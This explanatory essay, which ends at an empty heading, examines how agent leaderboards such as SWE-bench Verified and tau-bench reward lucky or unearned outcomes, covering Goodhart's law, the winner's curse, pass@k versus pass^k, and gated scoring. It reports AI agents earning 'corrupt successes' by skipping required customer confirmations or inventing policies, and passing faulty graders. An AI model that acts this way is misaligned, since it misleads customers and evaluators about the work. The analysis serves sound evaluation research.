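# How agent leaderboards reward lucky outcomes over sound behaviour

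## Agent leaderboards, proxy scores and unearned successes

An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold that lets it work through a task in many steps. At each step, the agent takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command or writing to a customer, and uses the response to choose its next action. The model only produces text, so developers build the scaffold from prompts, tools and control code that carry the model's output to a computer or a person and bring the reply back.

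Agent leaderboards are public tables that rank AI agents by a score, usually the share of a fixed set of tasks whose end result passes an automatic check. The score is easy to compute and compare, but it is a proxy for how well the agent would do the work if someone relied on it. The two can differ because an agent can pass the check through luck, through disorderly trial and error, by breaking a rule, or because the check itself is faulty.

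Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial, or run. A trajectory (also "transcript" or "trace") is the complete record of one run, including every tool call, output and intermediate result. A grader is the program, model or person that scores the run.

From there the arithmetic is short. The grader gives each run a 1 or a 0. If an agent makes n runs at each of N tasks and succeeds cᵢ times at task i, then

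score = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ / n)

and the leaderboard sorts the agents by that number. A good deal of information goes missing on the way. A trajectory of perhaps a hundred steps shrinks to one bit, and the distance between two agents shrinks to a difference in rank. On a benchmark of 500 tasks with one run each, a single task is worth 0.2 percentage points, and an agent that resolves 351 tasks sits above one that resolves 350 just as it sits above one that resolves 300.

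### How SWE-bench Verified and τ-bench grade a run

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the issue and the codebase as it stood before the repair, and must produce a patch. A program applies the patch and runs the tests.

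The patch has to pass two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the bug is gone, and the pass-to-pass tests check that nothing else broke. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that there is no partial credit, so a half-finished repair, a repair that damages something else and a run with no valid patch all count as failures. Jimenez and colleagues report that 40% of the tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, so in the other 60% a wrong repair has to pass only one test of the bug itself to be marked "resolved", provided it also passes the tests of existing behaviour, of which there are a median of 51.

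SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 of these tasks, which OpenAI presented as a more reliable measure in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Human annotators checked that the issue descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, nevertheless now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Scores also depend on the scaffold as well as the model, and Epoch warns readers that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. The official SWE-bench leaderboard ranks simple agent loops in the same table as systems that make several attempts and review them, with a separate comparison for readers who want to compare language models.

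The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has a set of database tools and a written policy to follow. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If the shop can do only one of the two, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. Under the shop's rules there is exactly one right ending: the database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is a product,

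r = r_action × r_output

where the first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one, and the second is 1 if the replies contain the required facts. By default the average of r over the tasks is the main score for comparing agents.

Both benchmarks score the agent's final result and give little weight to how it got there, and their designers had good reasons for this. A software bug usually has more than one fix, and Jimenez and colleagues consider it a strength that a model can depart from the developers' own solution. Yao and colleagues similarly argue that conversations about the same request can take very different courses, and that comparing databases replaces slow, noisy human judgments with a quick, objective one. Requiring a particular sequence of steps would fail agents that found another legitimate route. Outcome graders can also be too strict. Anthropic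 mentions an agent that "failed" an evaluation as written even though it had found a better solution for the user. But the more common worry, and the one most relevant to rankings, is that agents get credit they did not earn.

### Goodhart's law, and gaming without intent

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original remark that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) begins with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

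Manheim and Garrabrant state this more precisely. Someone has a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so they keep the options whose M exceeds some threshold. On a leaderboard, G is correct and dependable work within the rules, M is the pass rate, and the options are agents. They distinguish four ways M and G can diverge. In the extremal variant, selection pushes M into a range where its old relationship to G no longer holds. In the causal variant, the person selecting intervenes in a way that breaks the link. The regressional and adversarial variants matter most for agent rankings.

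The regressional variant occurs whenever the measurement is imprecise. Suppose M = G + noise, where the noise is normally distributed with mean zero for every agent. An agent with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also had a favourable error, so its true quality will tend to fall short of its score. Statisticians call this the winner's curse when it affects the top of a table. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the effects, because every inexact metric is subject to it. It is also fairly mild, since agents chosen for scoring above the threshold are still better on average than agents chosen at random.

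How mild the effect is depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law* derives only a weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. A pass rate lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot have errors of that kind or produce a perverse ranking in this way, but a trading agent's profit has no such ceiling.

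In the adversarial variant, another actor with its own goals causes the collapse. The usual example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant model the actor's goal after the reward as its old goal plus M. A company has this kind of goal when its sales or reputation depend on its rank. It may find a way to raise M without changing G, such as exploiting a quirk of the grader, or it may search harder for a high M, which makes the regressional effect worse.

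This can happen without anyone cheating and without the software having any aim. A developer who tries twenty versions of a scaffold and keeps the one with the highest score has selected, knowingly or not, for whatever the grader over-credits. Training can select for the same things. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that training sets for coding agents commonly keep the trajectories that passed and treat them all as equally good examples, so a model can learn brittle habits from runs that happened to work. Buyers then select on the same scores when they choose from the top of the table.

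Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a vendor's account of advice from an Anthropic engineer, describes a score that was inflated without any cheating. A newer model had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. In that evaluation, this harmless habit kept the model from triggering a defect in the test harness, and much of its apparent improvement disappeared once the engineer repaired the harness. This is one secondhand anecdote, but it shows that a small change in behaviour can be enough to inflate a score.

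### Four sources of unearned credit

The gap between M and G has several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

An agent can get a lucky draw in the runs or the tasks that happen to count. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each retail task of τ-bench. It succeeded in 79% of runs. It solved 92% of the tasks at least once and 58% all four times, so on 34% of the tasks it sometimes passed and sometimes failed. On those tasks, chance decides the result that a single-run leaderboard records, though the odds are not always even. The choice of tasks also matters. When Jimenez and colleagues gave the models the files that needed editing, Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, resolved 91, yet Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama had solved. Two agents with such different strengths could finish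 closer together, or in the opposite order, on another sample of issues.

A lucky pass is a correct result that an agent reaches through a weak process. Sahoo and colleagues describe two agents with the same issue to fix. One searches the repository in a few targeted steps, finds the cause, makes a small change and verifies it. The other tries a series of similar edits, loops through failed checks and eventually finds a patch that works. SWE-bench marks both "resolved". The second patch is fine, but the process behind it may not work on the next task, where the repository may be larger, the tests expensive or the actions irreversible. Sahoo and colleagues find that lucky passes make up a far larger share of some models' passes than of others'.

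In a corrupt success, the agent reaches the right end state but breaks a rule on the way. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent might issue a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires, and still earn the full reward because the database looks the same either way. Cao and colleagues use the term for task completions that a production system would have to reject, including cases in which the agent misinforms the customer, for instance by inventing a policy. They put the share of corrupt successes at anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters of reported successes. A corrupt success differs from a lucky pass in that the agent must have broken a rule, whether the run was tidy or chaotic.

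A false pass occurs when the grader accepts a result that is wrong or that the agent did not obtain legitimately. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a case from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A patch from the coding tool CodeStory passed the benchmark's tests, but only the developers' fix correctly raises an exception on an input with complex coordinates. The benchmark missed this because it runs only the test files that the developers' fix modified, and those may not cover everything a different patch can affect.

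The four can overlap in a single run, as when an agent blunders its way to a patch that is also wrong. They still need separate treatment because collecting more data, the obvious remedy for a noisy score, works properly on only one of them. More runs and more tasks reduce the effect of the lucky draw. They don't help with a test that accepts a bad patch every time, or with an agent that skips the confirmation on every return, where repetition only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Lucky passes fall in between. An agent that relies on blind retries may well fail on the second or third run and be exposed, but one whose retries work reliably enough will look as steady as a careful agent.

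Unearned credit reverses the order of two agents only when the weaker one receives enough more of it to outweigh the true difference between them, which is most likely when their scores are close. If every agent received the same amount, all the scores would be too high, but the ranking would not change.

### Outcome bias

People also judge each other by results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate a set of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the students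 rated a decision an average of 0.70 points higher when it turned out well.

Twenty students are a small sample, and each saw both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who said the outcome should not count.

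Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, or has little else to go on. An observer can also learn something about the odds from a series of results from similar decisions. A pass rate over 500 tasks summarises such a series, so it is much better evidence than one successful operation. But evaluators of agents have less excuse for relying on outcomes alone, because if they have kept the trajectory, they can read what the agent did at each step.

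## Theory of selection: when the top score points to a weaker agent

Because of the winner's curse, the top score on a leaderboard is usually higher than the agent's skill. Under narrower conditions, that agent is also worse than the agents just below it. In this section, "skill" means the share of tasks an agent would pass if it attempted every task of the kind the benchmark samples, and "noise" means the gap between that share and the reported score.

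### The best of ten equal agents

Suppose that ten agents each have a true pass rate of 78%, and that each makes one run at 500 tasks taken at random from a large pool. The standard error of each score is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 0.0185

or 1.85 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore 78 + 1.54 × 1.85, or about 80.85%, and the extra 2.85 points are the winner's curse. The runner-up averages 1.00 standard deviations above the mean, so first and second place end up about a point apart, which is five tasks, although the agents are identical. The agent in last place looks as much too bad as the winner looks too good.

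The inflation grows slowly with the number of agents, from about 1.0 points with two equal agents to 4.6 with a hundred. It shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, derive a general version. They treat the tasks as independent draws, and they assume that the leading agents have exactly the same skill and that a clear gap separates them from the next group. With K agents in the leading group and N tasks, the winner's expected inflation is then approximately

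E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] / √N

where the Z's are normal variables with mean zero and the same covariances as the agents' results on a single task. If those results are independent, the formula gives the 2.85 points again.

The agents' scores are correlated in practice because the agents attempt the same tasks. An unusually easy sample raises every score, and only the noise that the agents do not share affects their ranking. If every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 2.85 points to 2.0, and one of 0.8 reduces it to 1.3. For the two agents that shared first place on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, Xu and colleagues estimate an inflation of 0.90 points. They also note that keeping the tasks private does not reduce the inflation, because it comes from the sampling of tasks, not from tuning to known ones.

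A reader who picks the winner gets an agent that passes 78% of tasks, not the advertised 80.85%. Every other agent on the leaderboard also passes 78%, so the winner is no worse a choice.

### Discounting a score for its noise

Real agents differ in skill, so some of the winner's lead usually comes from skill. The share due to luck depends partly on how rare high skill is. The economist Gary Smith gives the example of a test with an average score of 50. A score of 90 probably includes some luck, because far more people have an ability below 90 than above it.

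If skill and noise are both normally distributed, the size of the discount has an exact formula. Let m and t be the mean and standard deviation of skill among the agents, and let s be the standard deviation of one agent's noise. Then

E[skill | score] = m + t² / (t² + s²) · (score − m)

The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the adjustment pulls every score towards the mean, and statisticians call this shrinkage. The noisier a score is, the more it shrinks towards m, from hardly at all for a precise score to most of the way for a very noisy one. For the ten equal agents, t and the fraction are both zero, so the best estimate for each agent is 78%, whatever it scored.

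If s is the same for every agent, shrinkage moves every score toward the mean by the same proportion. The order doesn't change, so the agent with the highest score also has the highest expected skill. The winner's curse is therefore a reason to doubt the top agent's score more than its rank.

This changes once some scores are noisier than others. Suppose skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 8. One agent scores 70 with noise of 10, and another scores 66 with noise of 3. For the first, the fraction is 64/164, or 0.39, and its expected skill is 57.8. For the second, it is 64/73, or 0.88, and its expected skill is 64.0. The second agent scored four points lower, but its expected skill is about six points higher, and it has about an 82% chance of being the better agent. The first agent would have needed a score of 86 to match the second's expected skill.

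### When nobody knows which agents are erratic

In that example, the reader knew how noisy each agent was, and a higher score from either one would still have raised the reader's estimate of that agent. A stranger result appears when the reader doesn't know which agents are noisy and has to infer it from the score.

Suppose skill has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Half the agents are steady, with noise of 3, and the other half are erratic, with noise of 20. The reader sees one score and weighs both possibilities with Bayes' rule:

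| Score | Chance that the agent is steady | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 72% | 52.7 |
| 60 | 48% | 53.8 |
| 65 | 14% | 52.3 |
| 70 | 2% | 51.4 |
| 80 | below 0.01% | 51.8 |

Expected skill rises with the score until about 59 and then falls. The steady agents' scores have a total standard deviation of 5.8 points, so a score of 80 is more than five standard deviations above their mean. For erratic agents, it is only about one and a half standard deviations above the mean. An agent that scores 80 is therefore almost certainly erratic, and an erratic agent's score is a very weak guide to its skill (the shrinkage fraction is 0.06). Above about 71, expected skill slowly rises again, but it would return to 53.8 only at a score of about 115, which is impossible on a percentage scale.

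On a leaderboard with five agents of each type, an erratic agent would take first place about nine times in ten. A reader would do better to choose an agent with a score near 60.

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, make this argument about people and firms. In general, they argue, higher performance indicates higher ability if skill alone can produce an extreme result, but may not if such a result requires luck. They conclude that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability, and that others should not imitate them.

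One of their two models has no erratic agents in the sense above, only luck that compounds. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains that simulated agents go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. Most of the agents have close to average skill. Without this feedback, the number of successes rises linearly with skill. With strong feedback, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. Feedback can add little to the totals of very skilled agents, who are rare and already succeed often, but it can add a lot to an average agent's total, and there are many average agents.

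An agent that succeeds at 90% of its trials, each independent of the last, has a 0.5% chance of fifty successes in a row. An agent that has even odds on its first trial and then always repeats that result has a 50% chance. A perfect record is therefore more likely to come from the second, weaker agent, unless agents of the first kind are about a hundred times as common. A record of 45 successes out of 50 could only come from the first kind, because the second always scores 0 or 50.

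Oikofuge reports evidence from the labour market that partly supports this. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol compared the earnings of 49,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test from military service. Test scores rose with earnings through the middle of the range and levelled off above about 600,000 kronor a year, with a slight dip at the very top. This is good evidence that extreme success stops being informative about ability, but weaker evidence that it indicates lower ability. The study also covers only men in one country, and doing a job well takes more than cognitive ability.

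### Thick tails and luck that persists

The top score can mislead even when the noise has the same distribution for every agent, if very large errors are common enough. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms, each equally likely to have a skill of 0 or 1. A firm's performance is its skill plus a random term that is set when the firm enters and never changes. In every period, the worst-performing 10% leave and new firms replace them.

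With normally distributed luck, the proportion of skilled firms rises over time. With luck from a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails, the proportion rises at first, then falls back to nearly the 50% it started from. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

By Bayes' rule, under the thick-tailed distribution, a firm with a performance of 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled, while a firm with a performance of 10 has only a 55% chance, because luck worth 10 is almost as common as luck worth 9. If luck were normally distributed, the chances would be 75% and over 99.9%.

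Denrell and colleagues then made a new draw of luck in every period, and the proportion of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions. A firm had to pass many separate tests to survive, and one lucky draw could not get it through all of them.

Rerunning an agent on the same benchmark changes only part of the luck in its score. An agent whose strengths happen to suit the benchmark's 500 tasks keeps that advantage until it is tested on new ones. It also keeps any credit that a faulty grader wrongly gives it.

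### Variance and first place

In all of these models, the agents' noise is given. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, the organisation theorist James March (1991) asked how a competitor's own noise affects its chance of winning. In his model, one competitor faces N identical rivals, each contestant's performance is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the best performance wins. If all the contestants were alike, each would win with probability 1/(N + 1), so the one competitor has an advantage when its probability of winning is higher than 1/(N + 1).

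Against a single rival, the advantage depends only on mean score. With more rivals, higher variance also helps, and a large enough increase in variance can make up for a lower mean. As the number of rivals goes to infinity, the mean becomes irrelevant.

Take a competitor whose mean is half a standard deviation below its rivals' but whose spread is one and a half times theirs:

| Number of rivals | Equal share of wins | This competitor's chance of winning |
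|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The high-variance contestant is the worst on average in all three contests, yet in the largest it is by far the most likely single winner. To win in a large field, a contestant must beat the best of many scores, which is usually far above average. A contestant whose scores vary widely reaches that level more often than one with a slightly higher average and less variation.

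March argues that learning can raise a competitor's average performance while lowering its chance of finishing first. Experience tends to make performance more reliable as well as better. If it only removes bad outcomes, the competitor is less likely to finish last but no more likely to finish first. If it also makes exceptionally good outcomes rarer, the competitor can become less likely to win. The argument does not depend on the normal distribution, since only the right-hand tail matters for first place in a large field. The effect of variability reverses when the goal is to avoid last place, where it is a disadvantage.

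### Why a developer who is behind should gamble

Competitors can also partly choose their variance. March argues that when finishing near the top matters a great deal, those with low average performance will give up some of that average for a better chance of a very high score.

Suppose the leading agent scores 80 with negligible noise, and a developer has an agent with a true pass rate of 76%. If the noise in its score is 2 points, its chance of taking the lead is 2.3%. If the developer can raise the noise to 8 points, the chance rises to 31%. Even if the riskier version is 2 points worse on average, the chance is still 23%, ten times the original. A developer rewarded in proportion to average performance would never choose that version, but one rewarded only for first place loses nothing if it fails, because fifth place and fifteenth bring the same reward. The riskier version loses its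 appeal if second and third place are worth nearly as much as first.

When the leader faces one challenger, it benefits instead from low variance, since variance in its own score can only put its lead at risk. The lead is harder to keep against many challengers. With twenty independent challengers at 76 and noise of 2 points, the leader keeps first place 63% of the time. If all twenty raise their noise to 8 points, it keeps first place less than 0.1% of the time. March expects the stronger competitors to respond by taking risks too, so that first place depends on the right-hand tails of the score distributions and average ability no longer counts.

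To get 8 points of noise on a 500-task benchmark, a developer has to take a gamble that affects many tasks at once, such as an untested scaffold change that could either help or break a whole class of repairs. Making the agent guess more on each task is not enough, because 500 separate gambles largely cancel out, leaving a standard error of 1.9 points at a 76% pass rate.

The developer can also exploit the winner's curse by trying many versions and submitting the best. March observes that several independent projects may beat one coordinated effort in a race for first place, even if their average result is worse. Ten versions with a true pass rate of 78% and independent errors have an expected best score of about 80.85%, which is higher than the expected score of a rival with a true pass rate of 80% that submits once. But versions of one scaffold tend to pass and fail the same tasks. If their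 errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score drops to 80.0%, level with the rival.

### Which of these conditions agent leaderboards meet

Agent leaderboards meet the conditions for the winner's curse almost by definition, because they rank closely matched agents by noisy scores. The conditions for a perverse ranking are harder to meet, and an ordinary pass-rate leaderboard meets fewer of them than one might expect.

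The models with erratic agents apply only when noise differs widely from one agent to the next, and the noise in pass rates mostly doesn't. For example, an agent that always passes the same 78% of the tasks in a pool is far more predictable on any given task than one that passes every task 78% of the time. Yet if each agent attempts 500 randomly chosen tasks once, both scores have a standard error of 1.85 points, because each result is a pass with probability 0.78 in both cases. The second agent's inconsistency may be a good reason not to deploy it, but it does not make the pass rate a less accurate estimate of the agent's skill.

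The noise is also small on a large benchmark. If the agents' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around an average of 78%, the shrinkage fraction with 500 tasks is 0.88, so most of a lead is real. With 50 tasks, the size of τ-bench's airline set, the standard error is 5.9 points and the fraction drops to 0.42. The ranking is then unreliable, though the top agent is still the most likely to be the best. Thick tails are also impossible, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

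March's model fits leaderboards in some respects. The SWE-bench Verified table that Xu and colleagues analysed had 173 entries, and publicity goes disproportionately to whichever is first. But the competitors in his model draw their results independently, whereas leaderboard entries share their tasks and often their language model. Both agents tied for first in that table ran on Claude 4.5 Opus. Because the entries' scores are correlated, luck separates them less, and most of the 173 were too far behind for a few points of noise to put them first.

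Unearned credit is more likely than chance to cause large errors that differ between agents. A grader that accepts bad patches may favour one agent's habits over another's, and developers differ in how many versions they try before they submit. For a reader who cannot see these differences, they act like the unknown noise in the table above, except that they persist from run to run. If unearned credit varies more between agents than skill does, a score far above the rest is stronger evidence of unearned credit than of skill. Whether it varies that much on a particular benchmark has to be measured, because a model of selection cannot determine it.

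Live contests with money at stake fit the theory most closely, because a trading agent's profit has no ceiling, a single bet can decide the result, and the agent or its developer chooses how much risk to take. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) use a formal model to show that accurately predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Careful forecasters rarely predict such events, so a correct prediction is more likely to come from someone who often makes wild ones.

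## Theory of scoring: when a change of metric reverses two agents

Two sensible scores can rank two agents in opposite orders even if there is no noise and we know exactly how likely each agent is to succeed at each task. This happens because one score counts something that the other doesn't. The order can reverse when a leaderboard starts to require repeated success, stops counting successes that broke a rule, or replaces a grader that makes mistakes.

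### Consistency

Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds at a given task in a single run, and suppose that its runs are independent. For that task,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

so pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With k = 1, both are the ordinary pass rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, accordingly treats them as upper and lower bounds on performance. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever patch works should care about pass@5. A shop whose agent handles the same kind of return all day should care more about pass^k, since every failure reaches a customer.

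Suppose agent A solves every task with probability 0.7, while agent B always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| pass@2 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| pass@4 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| pass^2 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| pass^4 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

A leads on the pass rate and on every pass@k, but B leads on pass^k from k = 2 onwards. B is an extreme case, though real agents sometimes come close. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the same pass^3 and pass@3, so each task had the same result in all three attempts.

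Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that raising the overall pass rate to the kth power generally gives a different number from averaging each task's pass^k. For B, that shortcut gives a pass^4 of 0.6⁴ = 0.13 instead of 0.60, and would wrongly leave A ahead.

### Why the curves cross

What separates A from B is how much p varies from task to task. For k = 2 the relationship is exact. If μ is the mean of p over the tasks and σ² is its variance, then

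pass^2 = μ² + σ²

pass@2 = 2μ − μ² − σ²

A has no variance, so its pass^2 is 0.49. B has a variance of 0.24, the most that a mean of 0.6 allows, so its pass^2 is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. An agent with a large variance concentrates its successes on certain tasks, which helps it repeat them but leaves it unable to solve others however often it tries. Variance therefore raises pass^2 and lowers pass@2 by the same amount, and the two scores sum to 2μ. Because the agent with the higher pass rate has the larger sum, at k = 2 it can lose its lead on only one of the two scores.

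B overtakes A on pass^2 when

σ_B² − σ_A² > μ_A² − μ_B²

which here is 0.24 > 0.13. If the two variances were equal, the left side would be zero and A would stay ahead.

At larger k, the whole distribution of p matters, not only its variance. An agent's pass^k always lies between its pass rate raised to the kth power and its pass rate. To overtake A, another agent therefore needs a pass rate above 0.49 at k = 2, above 0.34 at k = 3 and above 0.24 at k = 4. An agent that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest would trail A on pass^3 but beat it on pass^4, so the choice of k can decide which agent ranks higher.

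*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general condition. It defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. For A, the share is 100% up to τ = 0.7 and zero beyond it. For B, it is 60% at every τ above zero. The area under this curve is the pass rate, and pass@k is a weighted average of the curve that gives more weight to low values of τ as k grows. So if one model's curve is never below another's, its pass@k is never lower. The same reasoning works for pass^k, which gives more weight to high values of τ instead. Two agents can change places only if their curves cross, as those of A and B do at 0.7. If two agents have similar spreads and one is somewhat better at both easy and hard tasks, they keep their order at every k.

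Dragoi and colleagues' own results include such a crossing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on algebra with several reinforcement-learning methods and tested the resulting models on integration problems. The model trained with GRPO had a slightly higher pass rate than the one trained with KL-Cov, 59.7% against 58.6%. It also solved 66% of the problems in at least 20% of attempts, compared with 62% for the KL-Cov model. But the KL-Cov model solved 56.3% of the problems in at least 80% of attempts, compared with 48.7% for the GRPO model.

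Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each task of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. In one setting the models always chose the most likely next token. There, an agent based on a small Qwen model passed 29.3% of runs and another, OpenCUA, passed 25.9%, but Qwen's pass^3 was 16.6% and OpenCUA's 18.0%. Qwen kept 57% of its score when it had to succeed three times, and OpenCUA kept 69%. With only three runs per task, some of that reversal may be noise. Three stronger agents kept their order in the study's standard setting:

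| Agent | Pass rate | pass^3 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |

In each comparison, the agent with the higher pass rate was also more consistent, so the stricter metric, pass^k, widened the gap. If capability and consistency usually improve together, pass^k will rarely reverse a large lead.

### Crossings on pass@k

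The order can also reverse on pass@k when the agent with the higher pass rate has a success rate that varies more from task to task. An agent that solves every task half the time scores lower than B on pass@1 (0.50 to 0.60) but higher on pass@2 (0.75 to 0.60).

Researchers have debated such crossings mostly in reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers. This training usually raises a model's pass@1, but the original model sometimes catches up when both get hundreds of attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) shows how training can widen the spread of success rates across problems. The original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. The average success rate rose a great deal, but more attempts at the second problem no longer helped. Differences between very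 small probabilities also matter. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten thousand has a 2.5% chance.

Crossings of this kind seem less common than published graphs suggest. Yang tested nine public pairs of models at ordinary limits on answer length, and only one pair met a statistical test for a crossing, narrowly. With a higher limit and new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their original model somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. Milletarì and Kundu found that a fine-tuned Qwen model was clearly ahead of its original version on business tasks at pass@1, and that this lead almost disappeared at pass@20 but did not reverse.

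Dragoi and colleagues doubt that pass@k measures ability well when k is very large. On a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, the original model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 attempts, which a model could do by guessing. The objection is weaker for software repairs, where a random patch will hardly ever work, and for the small values of k that are practical for agent benchmarks.

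When a grader awards marks on a scale, somebody also has to choose the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* sets it at 0.75. Recomputing the pass^3 ranking from the same runs with pass marks between 0.60 and 0.90 gave Kendall correlations with the original ranking of between 0.74 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. If there are no ties, 0.93 means that about one pair of agents in 28 swapped order, and 0.74 means about one in eight. Pass marks close to 0.75 changed the order least.

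### Gating

A gated score counts a success only if the run also met every condition on a list. Let P be an agent's pass rate and c the share of its successes that break at least one condition. Then

gated score = P(1 − c)

and A falls below B when

P_A(1 − c_A) < P_B(1 − c_B)

Suppose A's pass rate is 0.70 and 40% of its successes break a condition, while B's pass rate is 0.60 and 20% of its successes do. A's gated score is then 0.42 and B's is 0.48. If the same share of each agent's successes broke a condition, A would still lead, but by a smaller margin. With B's share at 20%, A falls behind once its own share exceeds about 31%. If the pass rates were 0.70 and 0.69, A would fall behind at just over 21%.

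Cao and colleagues build their gate by multiplying the benchmark's 0 or 1 for each run by six more zeros or ones, so a run that fails any check no longer counts as a success. The six checks are whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes, and answered the customer's questions. On τ-bench's retail tasks, this gate reversed the order of two of the three models they tested.

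The value of c depends on whether violations fall in the same runs or in different ones, so it cannot be worked out only from how often an agent meets each condition. If an agent breaks each of six conditions in 5% of its successes, c is 5% when the violations always coincide, 26% when they are independent, and 30% when they never coincide. *From Pareto to Preference* (2026) constructs two sets of results with identical pass rates for accuracy, delay and cost taken separately, but different rates of meeting all three at once. Two agents can therefore meet each condition equally often and still have different gated scores.

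Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and suggest weighting violations by risk. Suppose instead that a violation removes a fraction w of the credit for a success. The score becomes P(1 − wc), and in the example A stays ahead as long as w is below 0.625. Someone who considers a missing confirmation half as bad as a failed task (w = 0.5) would choose A, while someone who considers it just as bad (w = 1) would choose B. Which of them is right can't be determined from the inequality. In some jobs, a violation such as moving money without authorisation may be worse than not finishing the task, and w should then be greater than 1.

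Gating can also make a steady agent look unsteady. If B always breaks the rules on the same tasks, its gated pass^4 is 0.48, the same as its gated pass rate. If each success instead has an independent 20% chance of involving a violation, its gated pass^4 is 0.60 × 0.8⁴, or 0.25. For A, with an independent 40% chance, it is 0.03.

### Grader error

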